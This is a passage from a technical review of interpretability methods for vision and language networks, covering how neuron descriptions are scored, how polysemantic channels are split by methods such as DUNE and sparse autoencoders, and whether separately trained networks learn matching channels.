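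Some methods allow a unit to have several meanings. Compositional Explanations, an extension of Network Dissection, searches for combinations such as "cat OR dog", and a later version divides the unit's activation range into five parts and explains each separately. Oikarinen and Weng's linear explanations add weights, as in "3 × dog + 2 × cat", so that the description also predicts how strongly the unit responds. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a method for language models. It samples texts from several levels of high activation, groups them by meaning and names each group. The user has to choose the number of groups beforehand, so the method can't discover how many meanings a unit has.

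### Scoring the descriptions

*CoSy* (2024) proposes a test for telling good names from bad ones, which works for any description. An image generator makes pictures from the description, and the tester compares the unit's activations on them with its activations on photographs of random other things. One score, AUC, is the probability that a picture of the concept activates the unit more than a control photograph does. Another, the mean activation difference (MAD), compares the average activations of the two groups.

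*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examined 18 such scores and found that most fail simple tests. It illustrates the problem with six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit is active for the first three, so its correct name is "pet". The paper defines recall as the share of activating images that show the concept, and precision as the share of images with the concept that activate the unit. IoU is Network Dissection's overlap score, counted here in images instead of pixels.

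| Name | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the correct name for a channel is "pet", only IoU scores it above "animal", "dog" and "cat". Recall is the same for "animal", which is too general, and precision is the same for "dog" and "cat", which are too specific.

The researchers turned this into two tests. They took units with a known or best available concept and recorded which images show it. In the missing labels test, they deleted half of these labels at random, which makes the concept too specific. In the extra labels test, they added as many false labels as there were true ones, which makes it too general. A sound score should fall in both cases. The table shows how often scores fell by more than 0.001 for units in vision and language models.

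| Score | Fell with half the labels missing | Fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| AUC, as in CoSy | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Correlation, top and random images | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, all images | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |

To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of the units in both tests, and also for simulated units that match a concept perfectly. Only five scores passed: correlation over all images, cosine similarity, IoU, the closely related F1 score, and AUPRC, a version of AUC designed for rare concepts. Researchers measure recall when they show people a unit's top images and ask whether the name fits. This was the usual check for years, but a name that is far too general passes it easily.

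Most of the failures occur because concepts are rare. Suppose that a channel has an activation of 1 for five images of pandas and five of buses, and 0 for 9990 other images. If its name is "panda", each panda image beats the 9990 inactive ones and ties with the five buses. Counting a tie as half, the AUC is

$$\frac{9990+2.5}{9995}\approx0.9997$$

and MAD is $1-5/9995\approx0.9995$. Both scores are nearly perfect, although the name covers only half of what the channel responds to. IoU is 5/10, or 0.5. Scores of the CoSy type thus barely penalise the most common mistake with polysemantic channels, which is to name one meaning and omit the rest. Oikarinen and colleagues note that all evaluations based on generated images share this bias, because the tester knows what each picture was meant to show but has no labels for other images that might contain the concept.

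They also checked whether each score ranks correct names above wrong ones for units with known meanings, mainly output units. Correlation did best, at 0.88 (1 is perfect), against 0.76 for CoSy's AUC and 0.70 for MAD. Cosine similarity came close but is sensitive to a unit's average activation. Passing these tests is a minimum requirement and doesn't prove that a score is reliable for inner channels.

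Zaigrajew and colleagues scored LINE both ways, on 100 units from each of six combinations of network and training images. LINE's average AUC on CoSy was 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect. LINE and CoSy use the same image generator, which gives LINE an advantage. With a different generator, LINE scored lower but stayed ahead. For the second evaluation, the researchers used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to estimate how well each photograph in a dataset fits the name, and correlated these estimates with the unit's activation. LINE again came first overall, but its correlation was only about 0.05, against 0.02 for CLIP-Dissect.

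LINE's lead on this second score hardly supports the researchers' view that its names fit the full range of activations, because a correlation of 0.05 accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in the unit's activation. SigLIP's estimates may be too crude to show the true relationship, and a name for something rare can't predict much about the many photographs without it. The two scores are compatible, because pictures of "weightlifting" can activate a unit far more than random photographs do even if the word predicts almost nothing about how the unit responds to everything else.

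## Can a mixed channel be taken apart?

No single name fits a channel that responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers, so researchers have tried to divide such channels into parts that each respond to one thing. Some keep the channel and sort its inputs into groups, while others abandon the channel axes and look for better directions in the layer as a whole.

### Sorting the inputs of channel 1660

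The channel for clocks and cauliflowers is number 1660 in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50. Hesse and colleagues use it as their main example. For an image $I$, they measure the relevance of channel $i$ in the previous layer by

$$r_i(I)=\sum_u x_{l-1}(u,i)\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{l-1}(u,i)}\sum_{u'}x_l(u',1660)$$

The derivative measures how strongly channel 1660 reacts to a small change in the earlier activation. Averaging each $r_i$ over a class's training images gives the class's average relevance vector. Their test for mixed channels compares these vectors between classes. The vectors for clocks and cauliflowers have a cosine similarity of 0.47, only just below the threshold of 0.5, so the two responses still share many inputs.

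An earlier method, *PURE* (2024), sorts inputs in a similar way without changing the network. It takes the images that activate a neuron most, computes how much each lower-level neuron contributed, and groups the images by those contributions. The grouping uses k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a preset number of groups. One neuron separated into "hairy dog" and "maze". The split is only "virtual", because the network still has no separate dog unit that a researcher could visualise or switch off.

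Hesse and colleagues build the parts into the network by inserting an extra layer with three copies of channel 1660. The clock copy loses its weights from earlier channels that matter mainly for cauliflowers, and the cauliflower copy loses those that matter mainly for clocks. Both copies keep the weights that belong to neither group, so these count twice. The network then subtracts the third copy, the residual, which has only these shared weights.

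The table shows an invented example with three earlier channels that respond to straight strokes, knobbly texture and strong contrast. Their activations are 4, 0 and 2 for a clock and 0, 3 and 1 for a cauliflower.

| Channel | Weights (strokes, texture, contrast) | Clock | Cauliflower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 3, 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Clock copy | 2, 0, 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Cauliflower copy | 0, 3, 1 | 2 | 10 |
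| Residual | 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |

For the clock, 10 + 2 − 2 gives back the original 10, and for the cauliflower, 1 + 10 − 1 does the same.

To test the method, Hesse and colleagues split every channel in the layer that met their definition of mixed. They measured the new channels' activations on validation images as a percentage of the original channel's activation.

| Images of | First new channel | Second new channel | Residual |
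|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Second class | −21% | 125% | 0% |

Each new channel responds strongly to its own class and slightly negatively to the other. If the reconstruction is exact, the two new channels minus the residual should give 100% in each row. The printed figures give 105% and 104%, and Hesse and colleagues do not explain the difference.

The test covers only the two classes used to make the split, and only images where the original channel mattered to the class score. It doesn't show how the clock copy responds to the other 998 classes. That copy keeps every weight not tied to cauliflowers, so if channel 1660 also responds to a third thing, both copies may respond to it too. The separation is incomplete even for the two classes, since a synthetic image for the clock copy still contains faint cauliflower patterns.

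The method also needs class labels and handles two classes at a time. Its success depends on the previous layer too, because no division of the weights can separate strokes from knobbly texture if a single earlier channel responds to both.

### Splitting a channel without labels

DUNE, a method by some of the same researchers, needs neither labels nor a residual. For each unit, Bağcı and colleagues collect the positions across many images where that unit is most active. Their main experiment uses 400,000 positions per unit, roughly 15% of those sampled, so the split doesn't depend on a few extreme images.

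At each position, the unit's value before the non-linearity is $\sum_j W_jq_j+b$, where $q_j$ is the activation of earlier unit $j$, $W_j$ is its weight and $b$ is the bias. The products $W_jq_j$ form a contribution vector. DUNE scales each vector to length 1 so that the grouping depends on which inputs were involved, not how strong they were. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then identifies dense groups of vectors and leaves out ambiguous ones.

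Suppose it finds $K$ clusters. DUNE creates one part for each cluster and divides every weight among the parts. If an input is clearly more important to some clusters than to the rest, their parts share its weight equally and the other parts get zero. If no cluster stands out, all $K$ parts get $W_j/K$. In either case, the shares add up to $W_j$. DUNE divides the bias too, so the parts always add up to the original value:

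$$\sum_{c=1}^{K}\Big(\sum_j w_j^{(c)}q_j+b^{(c)}\Big)=\sum_j W_jq_j+b$$

In the invented example, the strokes weight goes to the clock part, the texture weight goes to the cauliflower part, and each part gets half of the contrast weight. For the clock image, the clock part gives 9 and the cauliflower part gives 1. For the cauliflower image, they give 0.5 and 9.5. Both pairs add up to 10.

This equation holds for every image, including images not used in the clustering. But the addition has to come before the non-linearity. If two parts have the values 5 and −3, their sum is 2, but applying ReLU to each part before adding would give 5.

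Dividing the weights at random would also preserve the sum, so exactness doesn't show that the parts are meaningful. Bağcı and colleagues compared random splitting with DUNE on DINOv2, using two scores. The first measures how similar a unit's 100 top images are in the model's own representation. It was 36.2 for the original units, 35.7 after random splitting and 64.9 after DUNE. The second measures how well a single concept predicts the unit's activation on new images, as a correlation multiplied by 100. It was 10.5 for the original units, 13.4 after random splitting and 34.1 after DUNE. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the clusters rather than from having more units.

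HDBSCAN chooses the number of clusters, but that number depends on the minimum cluster size, which the user sets. A lower minimum produces more parts. Bağcı and colleagues adjusted such settings until DUNE had about as many parts as the methods they compared it with. In one configuration, DUNE split 673 of the model's 768 units, but this isn't a count of mixed units because another setting would give a different number.

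DUNE works on fully connected layers and 1 × 1 convolutions but does not yet cover other components. It also treats each unit separately, so parts of different units can represent the same concept. The parts are active most of the time and can be negative, which makes them harder to interpret than units that are usually zero. Splitting one layer of DINOv2 took 26 to 30 hours on a single processor.

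### Replacing the axes with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that rewrites all of a layer's activations at once. Its input $x$ is usually the list of activations at one position. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the standard form:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x-b_{pre})+b_{enc}\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{dec}z+b_{pre}$$

The encoder turns $x$ into a longer list $z$, and the decoder turns $z$ into $\hat x$, an approximation of $x$. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a direction in the space of channels, and the columns together form a dictionary. The entries of $z$ indicate how much of each direction to add. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

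$$\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the sum of the entries of $z$, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this second penalty.

For example, a dictionary for the six features on four channels in the discussion of superposition has six entries, each with a 1 in its feature's two channels. For each entry, the encoder adds those two channels and subtracts 1. When feature A appears alone, only its entry is active, and the decoder returns the correct activations of 1, 1, 0, 0. When A and F appear together, all six entries are active, and the decoder returns 3, 3, 3, 3 instead of 1, 1, 1, 1.

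The penalty also makes the active entries too small. If A's entry has the value $z$, the loss for A alone is $2(1-z)^2+\lambda z$, which is lowest at $z=1-\lambda/4$. With $\lambda=0.4$, the minimum is at 0.9, although the correct value is 1. A variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries. This avoids the shrinkage, but every input then has the same limit on active entries, whether it shows a blank wall or a crowded street.

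### What the reconstruction loses

Researchers often report the explained variance, $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always equals the average. Published values for vision networks differ widely. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 0.9978 for a dictionary of 8192 entries trained on aircraft images. *CFM* (2026) reports about 0.73 for a dictionary of the same size trained on CLIP features.

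A dictionary can easily achieve a high $R^2$ without separating anything. For 768 channels, a dictionary of 1536 entries could contain each channel axis and its negative. Since $\rho(\alpha)-\rho(-\alpha)=\alpha$, it would reconstruct every input perfectly and leave each channel as mixed as before. $R^2$ therefore means little without the number of active entries. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that, with 8192 entries for DINOv2's base model, raising the limit on active entries from 32 to 128 reduced the remaining error from 0.39 to 0.30.

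Sparsity can also discard information that a classifier needs. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) trained classifiers on the entries of $z$. For very sparse autoencoders, skipping the encoder's activation function improved classification of ImageNet photographs. The activation function had therefore removed some useful information by setting small values to zero.

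Bağcı and colleagues compared many methods on the same layer of DINOv2 by replacing the layer's output with each method's reconstruction and measuring classification accuracy. JumpReLU autoencoders pass on only values above a learned threshold, and matching pursuit chooses dictionary entries one at a time. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. Semi-NMF approximates the activations by adding non-negative amounts of learned directions.

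| Method | Similarity of top images | Predictability | $R^2$ (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.5 | 100 | 84.3 |
| PCA with 192 axes | 33.0 | 14.5 | 84.2 | 81.8 |
| Semi-NMF | 51.2 | 25.7 | 57.2 | 78.3 |
| Autoencoder, penalty on $z$ | 19.3 | 10.8 | 47.8 | 77.6 |
| Autoencoder, JumpReLU | 22.6 | 8.1 | 99.97 | 84.3 |
| Autoencoder, TopK | 47.6 | 26.7 | 88.6 | 82.2 |
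| Autoencoder, matching pursuit | 56.9 | 31.8 | 90.3 | 82.9 |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 100 | 84.3 |

The JumpReLU autoencoder reconstructed the layer almost perfectly, but its entries were less coherent than the original units, much as in the copying example. TopK and matching pursuit produced clearer entries and lost at most about two points of accuracy. DUNE had the best scores without losing accuracy, but the similarity score uses the model's own representation and can favour some methods. Clustering the layer's raw activations and using the cluster centres as directions raised similarity to about 80, but predictability was below 28.

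Three models that accept images compared the top nine pictures of units from different methods and chose the more coherent set. Semi-NMF won 78% of its comparisons, DUNE 67% and matching pursuit 57%, but Semi-NMF also lost six points of accuracy.

DUNE's results were weaker on ConvNeXtV2, the only convolutional network in the comparison. It raised the similarity score from 9.9 to 32.7, but predictability barely moved, from 18.2 to 18.5. Matching pursuit reached 33.0 on predictability, and the model judges ranked three autoencoders above DUNE. The autoencoders also barely reduced the network's accuracy. A variant of TopK missed about 15% of the variance, yet accuracy fell only from 86.74% to 86.70%. The strongest argument for DUNE, that it loses nothing, therefore has little practical weight for this network if it is used only for classification.

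Switching parts off is a more direct test of whether they are useful. Bağcı and colleagues suppressed the parts of a captioning model linked to one object, such as a cake. At DUNE's best setting, the object disappeared from 69% of captions, while 56% of the other objects in the original captions remained. The best autoencoder setting removed the object from 53% of captions and kept 60% of the others. Suppressing the original units removed it from 55% and kept 41%. Both methods allow more precise changes than the mixed units, but neither removes a concept cleanly.

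### Decomposing weights, activations or effects

Praggastis and colleagues apply singular value decomposition to a layer's filters, which can be done without images or training. For a 3 × 3 layer with 512 input and 512 output channels, the matrix of filters has 512 rows and 4608 columns. Unlike the channels, the directions that the decomposition produces have a natural order, from the most amplified to the least.

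However, the order depends on the channels' scale, which is arbitrary. In the earlier example, with filters (2, 1) and (1, 2), the strongest output direction weights both channels equally. Multiplying the first channel by ten changes the filters to (20, 10) and (1, 2), and the strongest direction gives the second channel 8% of the first channel's weight. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different strongest output directions.

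PCA also orders its axes, by how much the activations vary along them, but this doesn't guarantee that each axis has a clear meaning. With all 768 axes, PCA reconstructs DINOv2's activations perfectly, yet its similarity and predictability scores, 23.4 and 9.1, are lower than those of the original units.

PCA's axes also depend on the data. *P3CA* (Jamzad, Srikanthan and colleagues, 2026) fits them to one region of an image instead of the whole. On a photograph of puppies, axes fitted to a face captured 13.6 times as much variation in that region as axes fitted to the whole picture. Jamzad and colleagues display three axes as red, green and blue, and warn that the colours have no fixed meaning because they are coordinates in a fitted space.

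A contribution decomposition measures how channels affect the output instead of what activates them. A channel can be strongly active without affecting the prediction, or can lower the predicted class's score. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) compute how much each channel of ResNet-50 adds to the highest class score. They use integrated gradients, which averages derivatives along a path from a baseline to the actual input, so that the contributions add up to the change in the score. They then train a sparse autoencoder on these contributions. Each entry in its dictionary, called a mode, is a group of channels that tend to contribute together.

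Average $R^2$ was 0.85, about the same as for an autoencoder trained on activations (0.84), but the contribution modes matched classes better, particularly in the middle layers. For black widow spiders, removing the top 2% of channels in the two best-matching modes greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across classes, contribution modes identified the necessary channels more reliably than activation modes did. The analysis used only positive contributions, so it provides little information about channels that help by ruling out wrong answers. The modes also leave out channel responses that don't affect the chosen score, so they don't fully describe what the channels respond to.

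### The dictionary has an index too

Replacing channels with dictionary entries creates a new index, whose order is usually as arbitrary as that of the channels. Reordering the columns of $W_{dec}$, with matching changes to the encoder, leaves every reconstruction and the training loss unchanged. Adjacent entries are therefore no more likely to resemble each other than adjacent channels are.

The entries also need names. Researchers name them using the same photographs, word lists and captioning models as for channels, with the same weaknesses, and have far more entries to label. In CFM, 512 numbers per position become 8192 entries. The names still describe the entries only partially. Even DUNE's predictability score of 34.1 corresponds to a correlation of 0.34, so a single concept accounts for only about 12% of the variation in a typical entry's activation.

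A dictionary can also change when researchers retrain it on the same network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights between runs. For a dictionary of about 131,000 entries trained on a layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, the runs shared only 30% of their features. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

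*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that this can happen even with the simplest data. Suppose that every activation lies on one line, $x=av$, where $v$ is a direction of length 1 and only the amount $a$ varies. A dictionary could contain $v$ itself, but it could also contain two entries that lean away from $v$ on opposite sides:

$$d_\pm=\cos\theta\,v\pm\sin\theta\,u$$

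where $u$ is perpendicular to $v$. Since $d_++d_-=2\cos\theta\,v$, the right amount of both entries reconstructs $x$ perfectly (the negatives of the two entries take care of negative $a$). Any angle $\theta$ between 0 and 90 degrees works, and so does any perpendicular direction $u$. With $\theta=80°$ and two perpendicular choices of $u$, every entry of one dictionary is almost perpendicular to every entry of the other, with a cosine of only 0.03 in size. Both have zero error.

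This also makes it risky to judge an entry by removing it, because an entry can seem important only because it cancels another. At 80 degrees, removing both active entries gives a squared error of $a^2$, but removing only one gives about $8.3a^2$, since the remaining entry then adds a large amount of $u$ that was never in the data.

Training a TopK autoencoder that may use two or more entries doesn't penalize this solution. The penalty $\lambda\|z\|_1$ does, since the two leaning entries need a total activation of $5.8|a|$, compared with $|a|$ for $v$ alone. This fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that autoencoders with the penalty were more stable than TopK ones.

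Bağcı and colleagues found the opposite on DINOv2. They trained each method three times on the same data, paired the directions from different runs as well as possible, and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs.

| Method | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder, penalty on $z$ | 13% |
| Autoencoder, Matryoshka | 51% |
| Autoencoder, TopK | 81% |
| Autoencoder, archetypal | 87% |
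| DUNE | 92% |
| PCA | 100% |

Pairing thousands of random directions in 768 dimensions would also give about 13%, so these runs had almost nothing in common. But this autoencoder reconstructed less than half of the variance, which suggests that the penalty worked badly in this setting, so the comparison is weak evidence that the penalty itself causes instability. DUNE's 92% is also not quite comparable with the other figures, because DUNE has no random starting weights and its parts could be paired only with parts of the same unit. Its test mainly measures small numerical differences in the clustering.

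The differences between runs matter less if they affect only unimportant entries. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how often each entry reappeared in independently trained dictionaries. Stable entries carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while removing unstable ones usually had little effect. The unstable entries also tended to lie in the same lower-dimensional regions of the activation space in every run. Two runs might, for example, produce the same plane with different axes.

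Melander and colleagues report nearly identical results from different random starts in ResNet-50. This is consistent with the account above because they compared sums of all the modes related to a class, not individual modes, and such sums can agree even if the runs split them into different modes.

Archetypal autoencoders reduce this freedom by requiring each dictionary entry to be a weighted average of real activations, or close to one in the relaxed version. In the example with a single line, every such average lies on the line, so a strict archetypal dictionary can't contain the leaning entries. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports that, with this restriction, a TopK autoencoder learned separate entries for a rabbit's ears, face, body and paws, with more structure than the unrestricted version. On DINOv2, the restriction raised similarity between runs from 81% to 87% and predictability from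 26.7 to 33.0, but lowered $R^2$ from 88.6% to 84.8% and accuracy by about one point.

Matryoshka autoencoders address the order of the entries instead. They divide the dictionary into nested groups, and training requires a good reconstruction from the smallest group alone, then from the next larger one, and so on. If $\hat x_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ groups, the loss contains

$$\sum_m\|x-\hat x_m\|_2^2$$

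The first entries therefore have to represent whatever explains the most, and later ones can add detail. CFM uses six groups, from about 65 entries in the first to about 4400 in the last.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared such an order with the classification of living things. It used photographs of many species and group sizes of 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1536, the first four matching the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes and orders in the collection. For each entry, it took the 16 top images and measured how far down the tree of species each pair still shared a branch, then averaged over the pairs. This average depth tended to be greater for entries in later groups, which means they responded to more closely related species.

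The order is coarse because two entries in the same group can trade places without changing the loss. Only an entry's group indicates how general it is. The order also doesn't make the entries repeatable. On DINOv2, the Matryoshka dictionaries had a similarity of 51% between runs, compared with 81% for plain TopK.

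## Do separately trained networks learn the same channels?

Suppose someone trains ResNet-50 a second time, on the same photographs but from different random starting weights. We have no reason to expect channel 1660 to detect digital clocks and cauliflowers again, though another channel in the new network may. If every channel of the first network reappears somewhere in the second, only the numbering is arbitrary, and a name that fits a channel in one network also fits its counterpart in the other. If the second network divides the same information among its channels differently, the pairing of clocks with cauliflowers is partly a result of chance in the first training run.

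### Matching channels by their activations

To find counterparts, researchers run the same images through both networks and compare the channels of a layer. Let $x_k$ be the activations of channel $k$ in network A and $y_l$ those of channel $l$ in network B. Their correlation is

$$r_{kl}=\frac{\mathrm{mean}\big[(x_k-\mu_k)(y_l-\nu_l)\big]}{\sigma_k\,\tau_l}$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\nu_l$ are the two channels' means, $\sigma_k$ and $\tau_l$ are their standard deviations, and the mean runs over all images and positions. Multiplying a channel's activations by ten leaves its correlations unchanged, so the arbitrary scale of ReLU channels does no harm here.

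The result is a table with a row for each channel of A and a column for each channel of B. The table below is an invented example for a layer with three channels.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

The simplest rule matches each channel of A with its best match in B, but then A1 and A2 are both matched with B1, and B2 is left out. A one-to-one matching uses each channel only once, and finding the one with the largest sum is called the assignment problem. Pairing A1 with B1 first, because 0.90 is the largest entry, leaves A2 with B2 and gives 0.90 + 0.30 + 0.40 = 1.60. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.40 = 2.05, the best of the six possible pairings. A layer of 256 channels has too many pairings to try them all, but standard algorithms can find the best one without doing so.

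Even in the best pairing, A3 and its partner have a correlation of only 0.40. A matching always pairs every channel, so the correlations are needed to judge whether the paired channels are actually similar.

### Four copies of AlexNet

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four networks from different random starts, all with nearly the same design as AlexNet. Each classified about 59% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly. The table compares two of them. In the third column, several channels can share a partner. The last column gives the error from linearly predicting one network's channels using all the channels of the other.

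| Convolutional layer | Channels | No partner with correlation above 0.5 | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% | 0.170 |
| 2 | 256 | 37% | 0.372 |
| 3 | 384 | 63% | 0.434 |
| 4 | 384 | 92% | 0.478 |
| 5 | 256 | 75% | 0.484 |

A correlation of 0.5 is a lenient standard, since it accounts for only a quarter of a channel's variation, yet hardly any channel in layer 4 reached it. In the first three layers, the best pairs matched almost perfectly. Some channels therefore recur nearly exactly, while others seem to appear in only one network. Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which also detects non-linear relationships, and seven of the eight best pairs in layer 1 stayed the same.

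A channel with no single counterpart in the other network may still correspond to a combination of a few channels there. To test this, the researchers trained a 1 × 1 convolution to predict one network's channels from the other's, with a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero. Predicting each channel took an average of 4.7 channels in layer 1 and 2.5 in layer 2, rather than a mixture of the whole layer.

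Prediction largely failed in the deeper layers, even with all channels available. The errors in layers 4 and 5 were barely lower than the error of about 0.5 obtained with a penalty strong enough to suppress nearly all the weights. Li and colleagues could not explain the failure but suspected that the fitting procedure might be at fault. Their results support this suspicion, because a mild penalty reduced the error in layer 3 from 0.434 to 0.383. The deep channels may therefore be more predictable than the errors in the table indicate.

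The researchers also grouped channels with similar responses. In one group, channels 89, 90, 134 and 226 of the first network and channels 2, 39 and 83 of the second all responded to green objects. A one-to-one matching has to pair one of the first network's four green channels with an unrelated channel, so it can underestimate how much two networks have in common.

*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) reached a more negative conclusion. It looked for sets of neurons in two networks that can reproduce one another's responses within a fixed error, and found almost no matching single neurons or small sets, even close to the input or the output. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because whether neurons count as matching depends on how much error the test allows. A pair with a correlation of 0.5, for example, leaves three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

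### Counterparts in different kinds of network

If a channel recurs only in copies of one architecture, the architecture might be the cause. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) therefore compared eight vision models with different designs and training tasks, including three that generate images. The method resizes the channels' maps to a common grid and correlates channels from all layers, because matching channels may be at different depths. It keeps a pair only if each channel is among the five most correlated with the other. Using 1600 generated images, the method typically found about 50 shared concepts, including object outlines, skin tones and dogs' tongues.

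The researchers also tested whether the shared units affect what a generator draws. They lowered a unit's map to its minimum and searched for an image that fitted the changed map. In one case, this emptied a glass of beer in the image. Such a test gives stronger evidence than a correlation. The matches can still be misleading. One generator and one recognition model both responded where a dog's tongue would normally be, even though the dog's mouth hid it, so both may have learned the surroundings of a tongue.

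Mutual choice is also a weaker criterion than it seems. In the 3 × 3 table, pairing only channels that are each other's closest match keeps A1 with B1 and A3 with B3. The rule accepts the second pair at a correlation of 0.40 but rejects A2 with B1 at 0.85, because B1 is closer to A1.

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) checked the rule on untrained networks and found few matches, so training must create most of the shared units. They then counted shared neurons in vision transformers of up to 5 billion parameters, each paired with an image generator. The count grew roughly as the total number of neurons to the power of 0.5 to 0.7. A model with 15 times as many neurons would have about 4 to 7 times as many shared neurons, so their share of all neurons would fall to between a quarter and a half of its earlier value. The shared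 neurons also became more selective as models grew. Nobody has shown that channels in convolutional networks follow the same law.

Any average correlation needs a comparison with chance. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* matched one small language model with others and found an average correlation of 0.27 for the original coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation of the axes. For two copies of the model with different random starts, the original coordinates gave 0.30. Individual coordinates recur in these models, but most of the score comes from information that any set of axes would share. The best rotation the researchers could find scored much higher than the original axes. The paper cites a 2026 study by Khosla and others as finding that the original axes come much closer to the best rotation in convolutional networks. An earlier summary by Khosla and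 colleagues also reports consistent axes across vision networks with different architectures and training objectives. Li and colleagues did not test a random rotation, though one could hardly produce the near-perfect pairs they found.

### Measures that ignore rotation

Many comparisons of networks don't match channels at all. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares two tables of similarities between images. For network A, the entry for images $i$ and $j$ is

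$$K_{ij}=\sum_k x_i(k)\,x_j(k)$$

after subtracting each channel's mean. If $L_{ij}$ is the corresponding entry for network B, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2\;\sum_{ij}L_{ij}^2}}$$

The score is 1 if the tables are proportional. Rotating the channel axes doesn't change the tables. For example, two images with centred activations (2, 0) and (1, 1) have a similarity of 2. A rotation by 45 degrees turns the activations into (1.41, 1.41) and (0, 1.41), and the similarity is still 2.

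One-to-one matching is very sensitive to such a rotation. If the two original channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance, each rotated channel has an absolute correlation of only 0.71 with each original one. After a random rotation of a layer with 256 such channels, a channel's best match would typically have an absolute correlation of about 0.2, while CKA would remain exactly 1.

| Measure | Changes if channels are reordered | Changes if one channel is rescaled | Changes if the axes are rotated |
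|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching by correlation | no | no | yes |
| CKA | no | yes | no |
| Linear fit with any weights | no | no | no |

If two networks have a high CKA but their channels match poorly, they may arrange the images in the same way, with channels that correspond to different axes of that arrangement. A finding about distances between images in the first network would then also hold in the second, but a name for channel 40 in the first would not fit any single channel in the second.

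CKA can also be high when two networks share only part of their variation, because it gives most weight to the directions with the largest variance. Suppose two networks share one direction with a variance of 100, and each also has 100 directions, each with a variance of 1, that have no counterpart in the other. Half of each network's variation is unshared, yet CKA is $100^2/(100^2+100)$, or 0.99.

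*Visual perception of liquids* (2020) reports training one design 100 times from different random starts. The resulting networks had very similar activity, with CKA scores just below 1 in the first layer. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* (2024) cites earlier work that measured how consistently differently initialised networks relate images to one another. This consistency fell with depth but was still above 0.95 in AlexNet's third layer. In the third layer of their own AlexNets, Li and colleagues found no partner above 0.5 for 63% of the channels. The experiments used different training runs and the scores have different units, but together they suggest that the way networks relate images recurs more reliably than the individual channels do. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, also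 report that networks with very different designs share a set of dimensions, which are directions rather than single channels.

*Contravariance Theory* limits how far the two kinds of similarity can diverge. It proves that when two networks agree exactly up to a linear map in adjacent layers, some of their channels must match. The proof relies on the bend that ReLU puts in a channel's response where its input crosses zero, because no linear map can remove a bend. At least $m/d$ of the channels must match, where $d$ is the layer's width and $m$ is the smallest number of bending channels that can solve the task. If 64 would be enough in a layer of 256, the theorem guarantees a match for only a quarter of the channels. A softer version covers approximate agreement, but a high CKA doesn't establish agreement up to a linear map, as the example with 100 unshared directions shows.

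### Averaging the weights of two networks

Researchers can also match channels by their weights and check the match by averaging the two networks. Suppose network A computes $\rho(x_1)-\rho(x_2)$, with $\rho(x_1)$ in channel 1 and $\rho(x_2)$ in channel 2, and network B computes the same function with the channels in the opposite order. Averaging the weights position by position gives both channels the filter (0.5, 0.5), and the outgoing weights 1 and −1 cancel, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every image. Putting B's channels in A's order before averaging gives network A again.

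The usual test follows a straight line between the two sets of weights, $\theta_\lambda=\lambda\theta_A+(1-\lambda)\theta_B$. If $\mathcal L$ is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, the barrier on this line is

$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le1}\big[\mathcal L(\theta_\lambda)-\lambda\mathcal L(\theta_A)-(1-\lambda)\mathcal L(\theta_B)\big]$$

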